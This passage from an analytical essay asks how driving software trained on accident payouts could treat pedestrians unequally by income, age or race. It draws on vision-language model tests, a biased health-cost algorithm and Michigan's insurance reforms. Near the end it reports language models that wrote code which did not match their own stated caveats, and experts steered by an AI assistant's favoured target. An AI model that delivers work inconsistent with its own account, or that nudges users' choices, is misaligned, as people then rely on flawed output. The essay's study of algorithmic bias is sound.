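On injuries alone, the weaker protection outweighs the lower pay. The two would cancel out if the chance of a serious injury in the old car were 2.67 percent, a third higher than in the new one. If the chance were lower than that, the old car would be cheaper for the operator on injuries as well.

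Adding repair costs reverses the result, giving the planner a reason to take more care around the new car even though a crash is 50 percent more likely to cause serious injury in the old one. The totals would be equal if the chance of serious injury in the old car were about 4.2 percent, more than double the chance in the new one. NHTSA's figures for deaths show a difference of about that size, but between cars built about three decades apart.

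The result also depends on how the severity of an injury affects the payout. A worse injury raises the payout if it means another operation or another year away from work, but a death can lower it because the operator no longer has to pay for future care. The jury in *McMillan*, where the victim survived, recommended a sum about six times the highest average death claim in the two-neighborhood example. If an old car makes a survivable injury fatal, a planner trained on payouts could drive less carefully around that car because it protects people poorly.

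## Estimating income from a pedestrian's appearance

A car's price and model year offer clues to its driver's income, but for a pedestrian, a camera can record only clothes, an approximate age, perhaps a face, and whatever the person is carrying. If what it records predicts earnings, software trained on payouts could take more care around one person than another on the same crossing. It could not do this from the street's average income alone.

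Most of the recent evidence comes from tests of vision-language models, AI systems that answer questions about images. The tests weren't designed for driving, but they give some idea of how much a picture reveals about a person's income.

### Tests on videos and photographs

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. Several models and 60 human volunteers then tried to infer facts about each video's maker, and could answer "unknown". The table shows the results for the volunteers and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on income when it received still frames from the videos.

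| | Options | Random guessing | People | Gemini, when it answered | Share of videos Gemini answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 6 | 17% | 23% | 58% | 29% |
| Occupation | 22 | 5% | 30% | 68% | 43% |
| Age | 6 | 17% | 56% | 73% | 66% |

Gemini's income score is less impressive than it looks. The percentages correspond to Gemini answering for 31 of about 107 videos and getting 18 right. It was therefore right for 17 percent of all the videos, no better than guessing at random on every video. Given whole videos instead of frames, the same model scored 37 percent. Five of the 13 combinations of model and video format in the main results scored below 17 percent on income. Always choosing the most common income band would probably do better than random guessing, because the 58 people are unlikely to be spread evenly over the six bands.

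An operator could still benefit from a model that answers only when the clues are clear. Its planner could use an individual prediction for those pedestrians and the street's average payout for everyone else.

An earlier test on photographs from Reddit reached similar scores. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) used 82 images, each labeled with one of five income bands. The best model chose the labeled band for 50 percent of them, compared with 20 percent expected from random guessing. But the researchers had assigned the labels by looking at the images, and kept the labels that the poster's comments didn't contradict. The score therefore measures how often the model agreed with a person's guess, on images where a person thought a guess was possible.

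Tömekçe and colleagues found that more capable models tended to infer more personal facts correctly. The models in both studies are now old, so current ones may do better, but accuracy on income may not improve as fast as accuracy on other facts. In the 2024 test, the strongest model overall got 38 of the 82 incomes right and a weaker one got 41. When Zhang and colleagues told a model to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 32 to 43 percent on occupation but fell from 17 to 9 percent on income, though the fall could be due to chance.

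### Clues from the person and from the background

Both tests relied heavily on things a street scene may lack. Only four of the 82 income labels in the Reddit test came from images showing any part of a person. The rest came from things like rooms and possessions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiding one type of object at a time and asking again. Hiding the person did not significantly change accuracy on income, but hiding televisions lowered it by five percentage points. For occupation, hiding the person lowered accuracy by seven points.

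Models also tend to agree about backgrounds. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) used one model to filter scenes from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of homes at different income levels around the world. A panel of five models would have kept 96.7 percent of the scenes that the first model kept. The filter removed a relatively large share of the Dollar Street scenes, so the agreement applies to the clearer ones. The background behind a pedestrian on a crossing is usually a road, shops and other people's cars. It gives little information about the pedestrian beyond what street they are on, which the fleet already has.

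The clearest evidence on clothing comes from *StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026), which generated 500 artificial faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time, such as hair, glasses, tattoos or clothes. Six models then chose between pairs of words for each image, including "wealthy" and "poor". Clothing produced the largest changes. Across all 25 word pairs, worn or distressed clothes typically changed the chance of a favourable answer by about 17 percentage points, and business dress changed it by about 12. Only stylish versus unstylish rose more than wealthy versus poor.

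The people in these images don't exist and have no true income, so the test cannot show whether the models were right. The clothing images showed the whole body, while the originals showed only the head and shoulders, and this difference may account for part of the change. The same clothes also had different effects on different people. Smart casual dress made the models' judgments more favorable by 17 points for elderly faces and 8 points for young ones.

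A face alone can also change a model's estimate of income. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited the faces in 48 photographs of people at work, leaving clothes, pose and background unchanged. They made ten versions of each photograph that differed in apparent race and sex. When asked which of two versions showed the higher earner, the models tended to choose men over women, often favoured white men and often passed over Black women. In 79 percent of the pairings between groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same group nearly every time.

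The gaps were smaller when the same model was shown one portrait at a time and chose a salary band, likely in part because a slight preference can decide every direct comparison. A planner that must pass close to one of two pedestrians also makes a direct comparison, so a small difference in predicted payouts could determine its choice each time.

Uniforms and equipment may be better clues to income than faces, because they indicate a job and many jobs have known wages. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that correctly recognised a police officer from a uniform. It also describes models that relied on stereotypes, taking a turban as a sign of a farmer, a hijab as a sign of a carer and a beard as a sign of a business owner. *VIGNETTE* (2025) reports that models correctly identified high-status jobs such as doctor and pilot but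 made errors on coal miners and chefs.

Age probably matters more than any of these. Gemini estimated age far more accurately than income, and age affects damages because a retired person usually has no wages to lose. An older pedestrian is also more likely to die from the same impact. A planner trained to reduce payouts might therefore take less care around older pedestrians, when one trained to reduce deaths would take more.

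### How well people judge class from a face

Psychologists have tested people on a similar task with real incomes. In *The Visibility of Social Class From Facial Cues*, Bjornsdottir and Rule (2017) showed participants photographs of richer and poorer people's faces. Across four groups of participants and two sets of photographs, people sorted the faces significantly better than chance (50 percent with two categories). Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but with enough participants, an accuracy only slightly above 50 percent can be statistically significant.

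Which clues were useful depended on the type of photograph. Bjornsdottir and Rule found that attractiveness indicated higher class in pictures people had chosen for dating profiles. In neutral portraits, richer people looked slightly happier, and participants used that as a clue. The skill may not transfer between countries. In *Consistent Facial Cues to Social Class Across Two Different Western Contexts*, Bjornsdottir, Morgan and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in two countries, and people judged class accurately only for the Canadian faces.

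Even a weakly accurate system could affect how a fleet drives. Suppose a death claim would be $1.2 million for half of all pedestrians and $0.8 million for the other half, and a system sorts a share *a* of each group correctly. The average claim, in millions of dollars, is 1.2*a* + 0.8(1 − *a*) for people it sorts as rich and 0.8*a* + 1.2(1 − *a*) for people it sorts as poor. The difference is (2*a* − 1) times the actual gap of $0.4 million. The last column of the table applies the speed formula from the delivery-fleet example to each pedestrian separately.

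| Pedestrians sorted correctly | Predicted payouts | Extra fatal risk for those sorted as poor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1.00m and $1.00m | None |
| 55% | $1.02m and $0.98m | 3% |
| 70% | $1.08m and $0.92m | 14% |
| 100% | $1.20m and $0.80m | 38% |

At 55 percent, nearly half the people who bear the extra risk would actually have brought the larger claim.

### Learning from payouts without an income label

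A planner would not need to answer questions about income, as a model is asked to do in the tests above, and no one would need to label pedestrians as rich or poor.

A neural network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features, each of which responds to some pattern of shape or colour. Nobody chooses the patterns. Suppose one feature, *h*, happens to be 1 for people in business dress and 0 for everyone else, and the network predicts a payout of

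$$\hat{D} = b + wh$$

where *b* and *w* are numbers that training adjusts. At first *w* is zero and *b* is $100,000, the average payout. A quarter of past victims wore business dress, and their claims averaged $130,000. The others averaged $90,000. The network therefore underestimates the first group by $30,000 on average, and training adjusts *w* in proportion to the average of

$$(D - \hat{D})\,h$$

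which is a quarter of $30,000, or $7,500. Because this is positive, *w* rises. As it does, *b* falls, and the process settles with *b* at $90,000 and *w* at $40,000. A feature unrelated to the errors would get no consistent push in either direction, and engineers usually add a small penalty that shrinks such weights toward zero. Training therefore keeps the features that help to predict payouts, whatever they depict.

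Attribute removal is hard to apply to photographs, because engineers can't delete a pedestrian's clothes the way they can delete an "income" or "race" column from a table. They could blur faces, which would remove the clues that Chen and colleagues varied but leave the ones that most affected the models in the test by Kolli and colleagues. Blurring the whole person would remove the clothes too, but it could hide which way the pedestrian is facing and moving, which a planner needs. Engineers could instead pass the planner only a position, a speed and an outline, and discard the picture. That would remove most of the visual clues to income, although height and walking speed would still reveal something about age.

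### Enough claims, linked images and a usable distance

For any of this to happen, the operator needs enough past claims to learn from, and it probably doesn't have them. Even for a fleet as large as FedEx's, the rate Avraham gives comes to only about 146 deaths or injuries a year. If a fifth of the victims were pedestrians, that would be about 29 a year, and many of the injuries would be minor.

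A rule of thumb from statistics shows how far that goes. To have a good chance of detecting a gap Δ between the average payouts of two equally common groups, a researcher needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

claims from each group, where σ is the standard deviation of payouts within a group. Payouts vary enormously, so suppose σ is twice the average. Detecting a gap of 20 percent of the average would then take 1,600 claims per group, or 3,200 in all, which is about 110 years of pedestrian claims at this rate. A gap of 50 percent would take about 18 years. A large insurer that covers many fleets could collect claims much faster, but even in New York, recoveries above $100,000 for injuries of every kind came to only about 380 a year per million residents, divided among many insurers.

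A model trained on scarce data can still treat people unequally. If three people in red jackets happened to bring very large claims, a flexible model trained on a few hundred cases might learn to take extra care around red jackets, which would shift risk between people more or less at random.

Pretraining can also reduce the number of claims needed, because a network trained on millions of ordinary pictures already has features for suits, uniforms and grey hair, and the claims only have to set a few weights. An operator could also use no claims at all, and instead have a model guess age and occupation and then look up wages in public statistics. That would carry over the stereotypes about turbans and hijabs, since no real payouts would correct them. It would also require someone to write an income estimate into the software, which a lawyer or auditor could find more easily than a weight on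 an unnamed feature.

The operator must also link each payout to a picture of the victim before the crash. The claim file holds the amount, while any video is in the vehicle's records. A company whose vehicles carry cameras would have good reason to keep crash footage as evidence, so it could make the link for recent serious cases. Many older claims have no video.

The image must also be detailed enough to be useful while the planner can still act on it. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car needs about 28 metres to stop, allowing one second to react. At that distance, a camera with a 60-degree view and an image 1,920 pixels wide shows a person 1.7 metres tall as about 100 pixels high, with a head about 14 pixels high. Doubling the camera's resolution would double both numbers. Fourteen pixels are too few to show a slightly happier expression, though 100 may be enough to distinguish a suit from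 a reflective vest.

That person would fill about 0.15 percent of the image. Zhang and colleagues classed a video as a long shot if the person filled less than 10 percent. With this camera, that would include everyone more than about three and a half metres away. Average accuracy across all the facts they tested fell from 44 percent in close-ups to 37 percent in long shots. It could be much lower at driving distance, especially in rain or at night.

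### Drivers who yield unequally

A planner could also treat pedestrians unequally because human drivers do. For *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) had three Black and three white men cross the street one at a time in Portland, Oregon, while observers counted the cars that passed before one stopped. Across 88 crossings and 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men, and the Black men waited 32 percent longer.

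The men wore identical clothes, according to the transport research centre NITC, so dress can't explain the gap. For the same reason, the Portland results don't show whether drivers would stop more readily for a suit than for a torn jacket. With only three men in each group, individual differences in build or manner could account for some of the gap. The experiment also took place at a single intersection and included no women. A similar experiment in Las Vegas found that drivers yielded differently by race. Earlier research had found that yielding depends on other social factors, such as relative age, according to NITC's *Study examines racial bias at crosswalks*.

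The researchers observed drivers without questioning them and said they could not identify the source of the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Racial Bias Extends to the Crosswalk*. Concern about damages is an unlikely source among ordinary drivers. The experiment also measured pedestrians' delays, not injuries, although the researchers thought delays might increase risk.

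Engineers often train driving software to imitate what human drivers did in recorded traffic. If those drivers yielded differently depending on pedestrians' appearance, and the software's sensors capture the same cues, the software that imitates them best will also yield differently, even if its training target doesn't include payouts to accident victims.

Software that imitates drivers can even enlarge the difference. If each driver has a 60 percent chance of stopping for a white pedestrian, an average of 0.67 cars (0.4/0.6) pass before one stops. If twice as many pass a Black pedestrian, each driver has a 43 percent chance of stopping. Software that copied these frequencies would reproduce the difference, but software that always did what most drivers do in the same situation would stop for every white pedestrian and for no Black pedestrian.

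Real systems have some protection against this. A written rule that the car must yield at crossings would override behaviour learned by imitation, and engineers can discard recordings of drivers who failed to stop. A planner that receives only positions and speeds cannot distinguish the two pedestrians, so it would learn drivers' average behaviour. But it might still copy differences between places if drivers stop less often in some neighborhoods.

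A car might yield less often to Black pedestrians because it estimates lower damages for them, because it learned the habit by imitating human drivers, or because its software detects them later. Assigning the same damages to every pedestrian would address only the first cause. To gather evidence about which cause is responsible, an auditor could keep a pedestrian's race the same and change only clues to earnings, such as a work uniform. If the car's behavior followed local wages for each uniform more closely than it followed the behavior of human drivers, estimated damages would be the more likely cause.

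## A health-cost algorithm that was not given race

No one seems to have published an audit of that kind for a driving system trained on payouts. The closest measured case is from American health care. Hospitals used software that scored patients by their predicted cost, without being given their race, and gave extra care to those with the highest scores. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

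### Who was sicker at the same score

The extra care, called high-risk care management, gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. It is expensive, so places are limited. The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which covered age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and detailed costs. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The program automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile, and doctors considered those above the 55th. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

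Outside researchers can rarely examine commercial software closely, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, scores and later medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of about 26 percent. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, kidney failure, anemia, cholesterol and hypertension.

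The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is the study's best-known result, but it probably overstates what better software could do. The simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, and it never moved sick white patients up from below the cutoff.

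Black patients were sicker on average than white patients, but their scores were not high enough to reflect it. They accounted for about 12 percent of the records and 17.7 percent of the automatic selections, and their average score was slightly higher than white patients'. Someone who compared only those figures would have missed the problem and might have concluded that the software favored Black patients.

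### Accurate about cost

Spending on a patient depends on how ill the patient is and how much care the patient gets. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when the researchers matched the particular illnesses. Lack of insurance can't explain the difference, because all the patients were insured. The paper suggests that transport, work and child care make it harder for poorer patients to get care, and that mistrust or doctors' attitudes may also reduce the care Black patients get.

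A model trained on spending learns this difference along with everything else that affects spending. The claims contain each patient's history, and a patient who saw few specialists last year will probably see few next year, so the model can predict spending without inferring anyone's race. The hospital then treated the predicted cost as a measure of need.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Among those in the top 5 percent of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost no racial bias. The unequal treatment came from using cost to measure need, so predicting cost more accurately would not have removed it.

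The doctors did not correct much of it either. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, while 18.3 percent would have been if the program had picked at random among patients with similar scores. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the target directly by training three new models on the hospital's data. The models used the same method, left out race, and differed only in their target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

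| Training target | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model found sick patients more accurately, though it was worse at finding expensive ones.

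The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When it and the researchers replaced cost with an index combining cost and health, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. The other inputs and the training process stayed the same.

### From illness to injury

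For a fleet, the payout corresponds to medical cost and the injury to illness. Suppose a serious injury costs the fleet $1 million if the victim is from group A and $600,000 if the victim is from group B. A model correctly predicts an average payout of $60,000 per crash for each of two people, one from each group. The person from A then has a 6 percent chance of serious injury in a crash, and the person from B has a 10 percent chance. A planner that takes equal care around both neglects the person in more danger, just as the hospital neglected the sicker of two patients with the same score.

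The comparison is limited because the health software allocated extra help, whereas a planner trained on payouts would impose risk on people who had not sought the fleet's services. A patient with a low score missed an extra service but kept ordinary care, and a doctor could still step in. No one would review each of the planner's decisions before the van acted on it.

The health software also had far more data, because every insured patient has a yearly cost, whereas even a large fleet has few injury claims. A fleet's payout model could therefore be badly wrong about individual streets in ways that the health software, with millions of patients, was not.

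The hospital study also established which group had lower costs at a given level of illness. With accidents, the group with lower costs may vary by place and type of injury, as the New York claims suggest. The hospital study shows how an algorithm that predicts costs can treat groups unequally even when it isn't given race, but we can't infer from it which neighborhoods a fleet would treat worse.

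### Three remedies on two streets

An invented example shows what different repairs would do. A fleet's vans pass equally many people in North and South, and at normal speed they would cause 100 crashes a year in each. Group A makes up 80 percent of the people in North and 20 percent in South, and the rest are in Group B. Serious injuries cost the fleet the amounts given above, every serious injury leads to a successful claim, and other crashes cost nothing. Crashes tend to be harder in South, where 12 percent cause a serious injury, than in North, where 10 percent do.

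The fleet's vans can slow down for only half the people they pass, and they slow down for those with the highest predictions. Slowing down halves the chance of a crash.

| What the fleet does | Prediction per crash | Vans slow down for | Serious injuries to A | Serious injuries to B | Total payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts payouts, using group and street | North: A $100,000, B $60,000; South: A $120,000, B $72,000 | Everyone in A | 5.2 | 11.6 | $12.16m |
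| Deletes the group | North $92,000; South $81,600 | Everyone in North | 6.4 | 10.6 | $12.76m |
| Deletes the group and the street | $86,800 everywhere | Half the people, at random | 7.8 | 8.7 | $13.02m |
| Deletes the group and predicts serious injuries | North 10%; South 12% | Everyone in South | 9.2 | 6.8 | $13.28m |

Deleting the group variable removes only about a third of the gap in injuries between A and B. As in the delivery-fleet example, the prediction for each street averages the two groups' payouts, so the vans protect North even though crashes in South are worse. Total injuries rise slightly, from 16.8 to 17.0, because members of A in South lose their protection.

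Scrubbing removes features correlated with the group as well as the group label itself, so the vans can no longer tell the streets apart. Most of the gap disappears, and the rest reflects the harder crashes in South. But the fleet also loses the information that South is more dangerous. A real fleet would have to scrub clothing, vehicle type and hour too, wherever they carried information about the group. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, call this a hard choice, since most data are biased and a developer may have to either discard all the data or keep some of the bias.

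Changing the target to serious injuries gives the lowest total, 16.0. The fleet can keep using the street as an input, because it now directs care to where crashes are worse. Deleting group membership makes no difference, since it adds no information about injuries once the street is known. The outcome is still unequal, with members of A now suffering more of the injuries because the fleet takes all its extra care in South. They could reasonably object to that all-or-nothing rule, but the fleet would at least be responding to danger rather than to the damages it would owe a victim.

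The last column shows why a fleet might resist changing the target from payouts to injuries. Compared with deleting the group, changing the target prevents one serious injury a year but costs the fleet $520,000 more in payouts. The hospitals' program was supposed to find patients who would benefit from care, so the manufacturer could improve its product by correcting the target. A fleet that predicts payouts already has the right target for estimating its own bills. It would lose money by counting injuries instead, so it might not switch unless a law or a regulator required it.

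### When removing features helps

Obermeyer's group argued strongly for changing the target in a later guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, quotes its advice that a model aimed at a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs, and that developers should focus on what the model predicts. According to the guide, race and ZIP code may even help a model predict the right target. Manski, who is writing about medical risk scores, thinks anyone who proposes omitting race from them should explain why the social benefit exceeds the harm to patients from less accurate predictions.

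Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that the choice of inputs can matter a good deal even when a model still predicts the wrong target. They used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which the 2019 researchers had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted future cost. One used 150 facts about each patient, including race, sex, age and past costs. The other left out demographics and past costs and used 128 facts about current health. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients.

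The comparison shows that a developer who has to predict cost can reduce the damage by dropping inputs that reflect access to care more than health. It removed several kinds of information together, and removing past costs may well account for most of the improvement. It doesn't show that deleting race alone would have worked, since the original software already left race out.

The paper also gives a condition for when this works. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the proxy the model predicts, *X* the features it keeps and *Z* a feature it might drop. If the prediction is linear in *Z*, dropping *Z* reduces the average squared error on the true outcome whenever

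$$E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z \mid X)] \quad\text{and}\quad E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y',Z \mid X)]$$

have opposite signs. In words, the feature should go if it raises the predicted proxy while the true outcome tends to fall, or the reverse.

The two streets meet this condition. Crashes in South have lower payouts but more serious injuries, so dropping the street reduced total injuries from 17.0 to 16.5. If only 8 percent of crashes in South caused a serious injury, payouts and injuries would both be lower there, and dropping the street would raise the total from 13.0 to 13.5. A fleet operator can't tell from payouts alone which case applies. It needs at least some injury records, and with enough of them it could train on injuries directly.

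### Choosing a better target

Later work has mostly supported the finding about cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three targets using a measure of how differently a model learns from each group's data. Black and white high-risk patients differed significantly on this measure when the target was total or avoidable cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the groups differed on all three targets.

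A replacement target can also be biased. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examines a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes. The model underestimates the risk of having diabetes for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, because people who see doctors less often are less likely to be diagnosed. The hospital study's count of chronic conditions also relied on diagnoses, so it may have missed some illness among Black patients and understated the gap.

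Injury records could mislead a fleet operator in the same way. If hospital staff underestimate Black patients' injuries, as research cited in *The Color of Pain* suggests, a model trained on recorded severity would reproduce those underestimates. An operator that measured severity by the size of the hospital bill would again be using cost as a proxy. Deaths and broken bones are safer measures because they leave less room for judgment, though they are rarer.

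Some researchers want developers to examine prediction targets before training starts. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks those who publish health data to flag labels at high risk of bias, and mentions cost as a stand-in for need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost measure would have passed a conventional validity check. That seems right if the check compares predictions with spending. A comparison of predictions with illness, separated by race, exposed the problem in 2019.

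*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts its intended outcome better than one it should not predict. In a university admissions example, the test could establish that the model predicted its intended outcome better than it predicted gender, but could not establish the same for race. An auditor might adapt the test to check whether a payout model predicts serious injury better than it predicts high income. Passing would be some evidence in the fleet's favor, but failing would be inconclusive because sound models can also fail the test.

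Even a good target can produce misleading predictions once the software's decisions affect the records. In the example, a fleet that predicts injuries slows down in South, where serious injuries fall from 12 a year to 6, while North still has 10. A model retrained on those yearly totals would rate North as more dangerous, and the fleet would slow down there instead. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency. One fix is to train only on cases that did not receive the extra care, but the fleet in the example has no normal-speed trips through South to train on.

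Zhang and Coston tested whether AI systems that write prediction software detect the problem. They gave 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks in child welfare, health care and employment. Without a hint, none of the first six models tested wrote code that addressed the problem in the health or child-welfare tasks. Five newer models did so in 2 percent of health responses and 23 percent of child-welfare responses. Another result was that 40 percent of the newer models' health responses mentioned the problem but included code that did not address it. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the method, the success rate reached 99 to 100 percent.

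The experiment did not test whether a model would question cost as a measure of need, or payouts as a measure of harm. People may not correct a poor choice of target either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly assigned to favor. An engineer who asks an AI assistant to reduce a fleet's accident costs could easily end up with payouts as the target, since that is what the request literally describes.

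## Car insurers after ZIP codes were restricted

Changing the training target helped the hospital's Black patients more than leaving out race had. Car insurance regulators have mostly left the target unchanged and instead banned some proxies along with the protected attributes. In 2019 Michigan barred insurers from pricing by sex, education or ZIP code, and the results suggest how a similar ban might affect a fleet's payout model.

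The comparison is loose, because insurers set premiums by predicting what a policyholder's crashes will cost the insurer, not what a particular victim could claim. Insurers also rate drivers by home address, while a fleet operator would consider the street its van is on. And Michigan has a no-fault system, in which a driver's own insurer pays for the driver's injuries through personal injury protection (PIP). A high premium in Detroit therefore doesn't mean that injuring someone there is expensive.

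### Michigan's ban and its exception

Section 2111 of *The Insurance Code of 1956*, which the Michigan Legislature amended in 2019, bars insurers from basing car insurance rates on sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation, credit score or the "postal zone" where the customer lives. The next subsection still lets insurers group risks "by territory", so they can set rates by county, by census tract or by areas they have drawn themselves.

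The section contains one explicit rule against a proxy, which lets insurers count the licensed drivers in a household but not as an indirect measure of marital status. No similar rule stops them from using territory as an indirect measure of race. They may also use a car's make, model and price, and for PIP they may use earned income, presumably because that coverage replaces lost wages. A 2019 bill in the Michigan Legislature would have forbidden grouping by territory, but the current statute allows it.

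For The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024), reporters from the technology news site and Detroit's Outlier Media examined what insurers did next. They used state-approved rate filings to isolate the part of each price that depends on the customer's address, ranked each insurer's territories by that part, and counted who lived in the most expensive fifth. Statewide, about 13 percent of Michigan's population is Black and 74 percent is White.

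| Insurer | Map before the reform | Map after | Black residents in the most expensive fifth | White residents in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | ZIP codes | 78,015 squares | 69% | 28% |
| State Farm | ZIP codes | About 176,700 squares | 62% | Under 10% |
| Auto Club | Counties | Census tracts | 58% | 7% |
| Citizens | Census block groups | Census block groups | 57% | 7% |
| Liberty Mutual | ZIP codes | 83 counties | 76% | 41% |

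Only Allstate's and Liberty Mutual's filings allowed a comparison with the years before the reform. At Allstate, the share of Black residents living in the most expensive fifth of areas rose from 67 to 69 percent, and the share of White residents rose from 19 to 28 percent. At Liberty Mutual, the share rose from 74 to 76 percent for Black residents and from 26 to 41 percent for White residents. The racial gap narrowed at both companies, but only because a larger share of White residents lived in the expensive areas.

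These rankings don't show what anyone paid. Redrawing a map also changes how many people live in its most expensive fifth, and under Liberty Mutual's new map, half the state's population lives in the most expensive fifth of counties. The two-point rises are therefore weak evidence that the reform made things worse for Black residents, though they are better evidence that it didn't move many of them out of the most expensive areas.

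According to Allstate's filings, so little changed there because the company calculated the price for each new square from the old prices of the ZIP codes the square overlapped, to avoid large changes in customers' rates. The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024) reports that 84 percent of the borders with big price jumps still followed the Census Bureau's approximate ZIP code boundaries.

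Liberty Mutual's larger territories removed some local differences. The company charges the same location rate throughout Wayne County, which includes both Detroit and the rich suburb of Grosse Pointe Farms. Auto Club's location adjustment is 50 percent higher in Cornerstone Village, a mostly Black part of Detroit, than in Grosse Pointe Farms, less than ten minutes away.

Areas with a larger share of Black residents did not always have higher rates. One Auto Club territory in Detroit was 86 percent Black but had a location rate close to the state median. State Farm's rates were about 40 percent higher on average just south of 8 Mile Road, Detroit's northern boundary, than just north of it. The Markup found such gaps even between majority-Black neighborhoods on opposite sides of the road, so something about being inside the city also seems to affect rates. Allstate's and Liberty Mutual's most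 expensive territories were spread about evenly across income levels, but State Farm tended to charge more in poorer areas.

### What happened to premiums

Average premiums at first fell 18 percent both statewide and in Detroit, so Detroit drivers still paid about twice the state average. According to *Despite cost dip, Michigan auto insurance still high with persistent racial disparities* (2021), from Poverty Solutions, a University of Michigan research centre, the statewide average fell from $3,106 in 2019 to $2,535 in 2020, and Detroit's fell from $6,314 to $5,146.

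In the 37 ZIP codes where most residents were Black, the average premium was $5,500 in 2019. That was before the ban, so the figure can't show whether the gap later narrowed. In *Building on Michigan's Auto Insurance Reform Law*, Nothaft and Cooney (2021) concluded that the law had reduced premiums for everyone but done nothing about discriminatory pricing by race. Their assessment was early, since the law's provisions only began to take effect in July 2020.

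The law that banned the use of ZIP codes also stopped requiring drivers to buy unlimited PIP and capped medical fees, so the fall in premiums doesn't show that the ban saved anyone money. A study for the state by the actuarial firm Milliman attributed the savings to PIP, where costs fell by $368 on average (Insurance Journal, 2025). Some drivers' premiums fell because they bought less coverage. By 2024 nearly 30 percent had chosen a lower coverage limit, according to Bridge Michigan's *Did auto insurance overhaul help Michigan motorists*.

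The relief also seems to have been uneven and short-lived. In a survey reported in Michigan Public's *New research indicates drivers in Detroit paying high rates for inferior car* (2022), nearly 36 percent of respondents said their premiums had gone up after the law passed. Bankrate's *Michigan car insurance reform bill promised fairer premiums* says rates fell briefly and then rose.

### How a refitted model replaces a missing feature

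An insurer can partly offset a ban on using ZIP codes even without drawing a new map. Suppose it has 100 drivers and knows whether each one lives in an expensive ZIP code and whether each one has a low insurance score. Ignoring expenses and profit, it charges each driver the expected cost of their claims.

| Drivers | Number | Price using ZIP code and score | Price using score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
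| Expensive ZIP code, low score | 40 | $2,200 | $2,000 |
| Expensive ZIP code, good score | 10 | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| Cheap ZIP code, low score | 10 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Cheap ZIP code, good score | 40 | $1,000 | $1,200 |

Let *z* be 1 for the expensive ZIP code and 0 for the cheap one, and *s* be 1 for a low score and 0 for a good one. A regression on both features gives

$$\text{price} = 1{,}000 + 1{,}000z + 200s$$

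If the insurer deletes *z* and fits the model again, it gets

$$\text{price} = 1{,}200 + 800s$$

The extra charge for a low score has quadrupled, although nobody's score or claims have changed. Of the drivers with low scores, 80 percent live in the expensive ZIP code, compared with 20 percent of those with good scores. The score therefore picks up that difference, 60 percent, of the $1,000 that the model used to attach to the ZIP code:

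$$200 + 1{,}000 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 800$$

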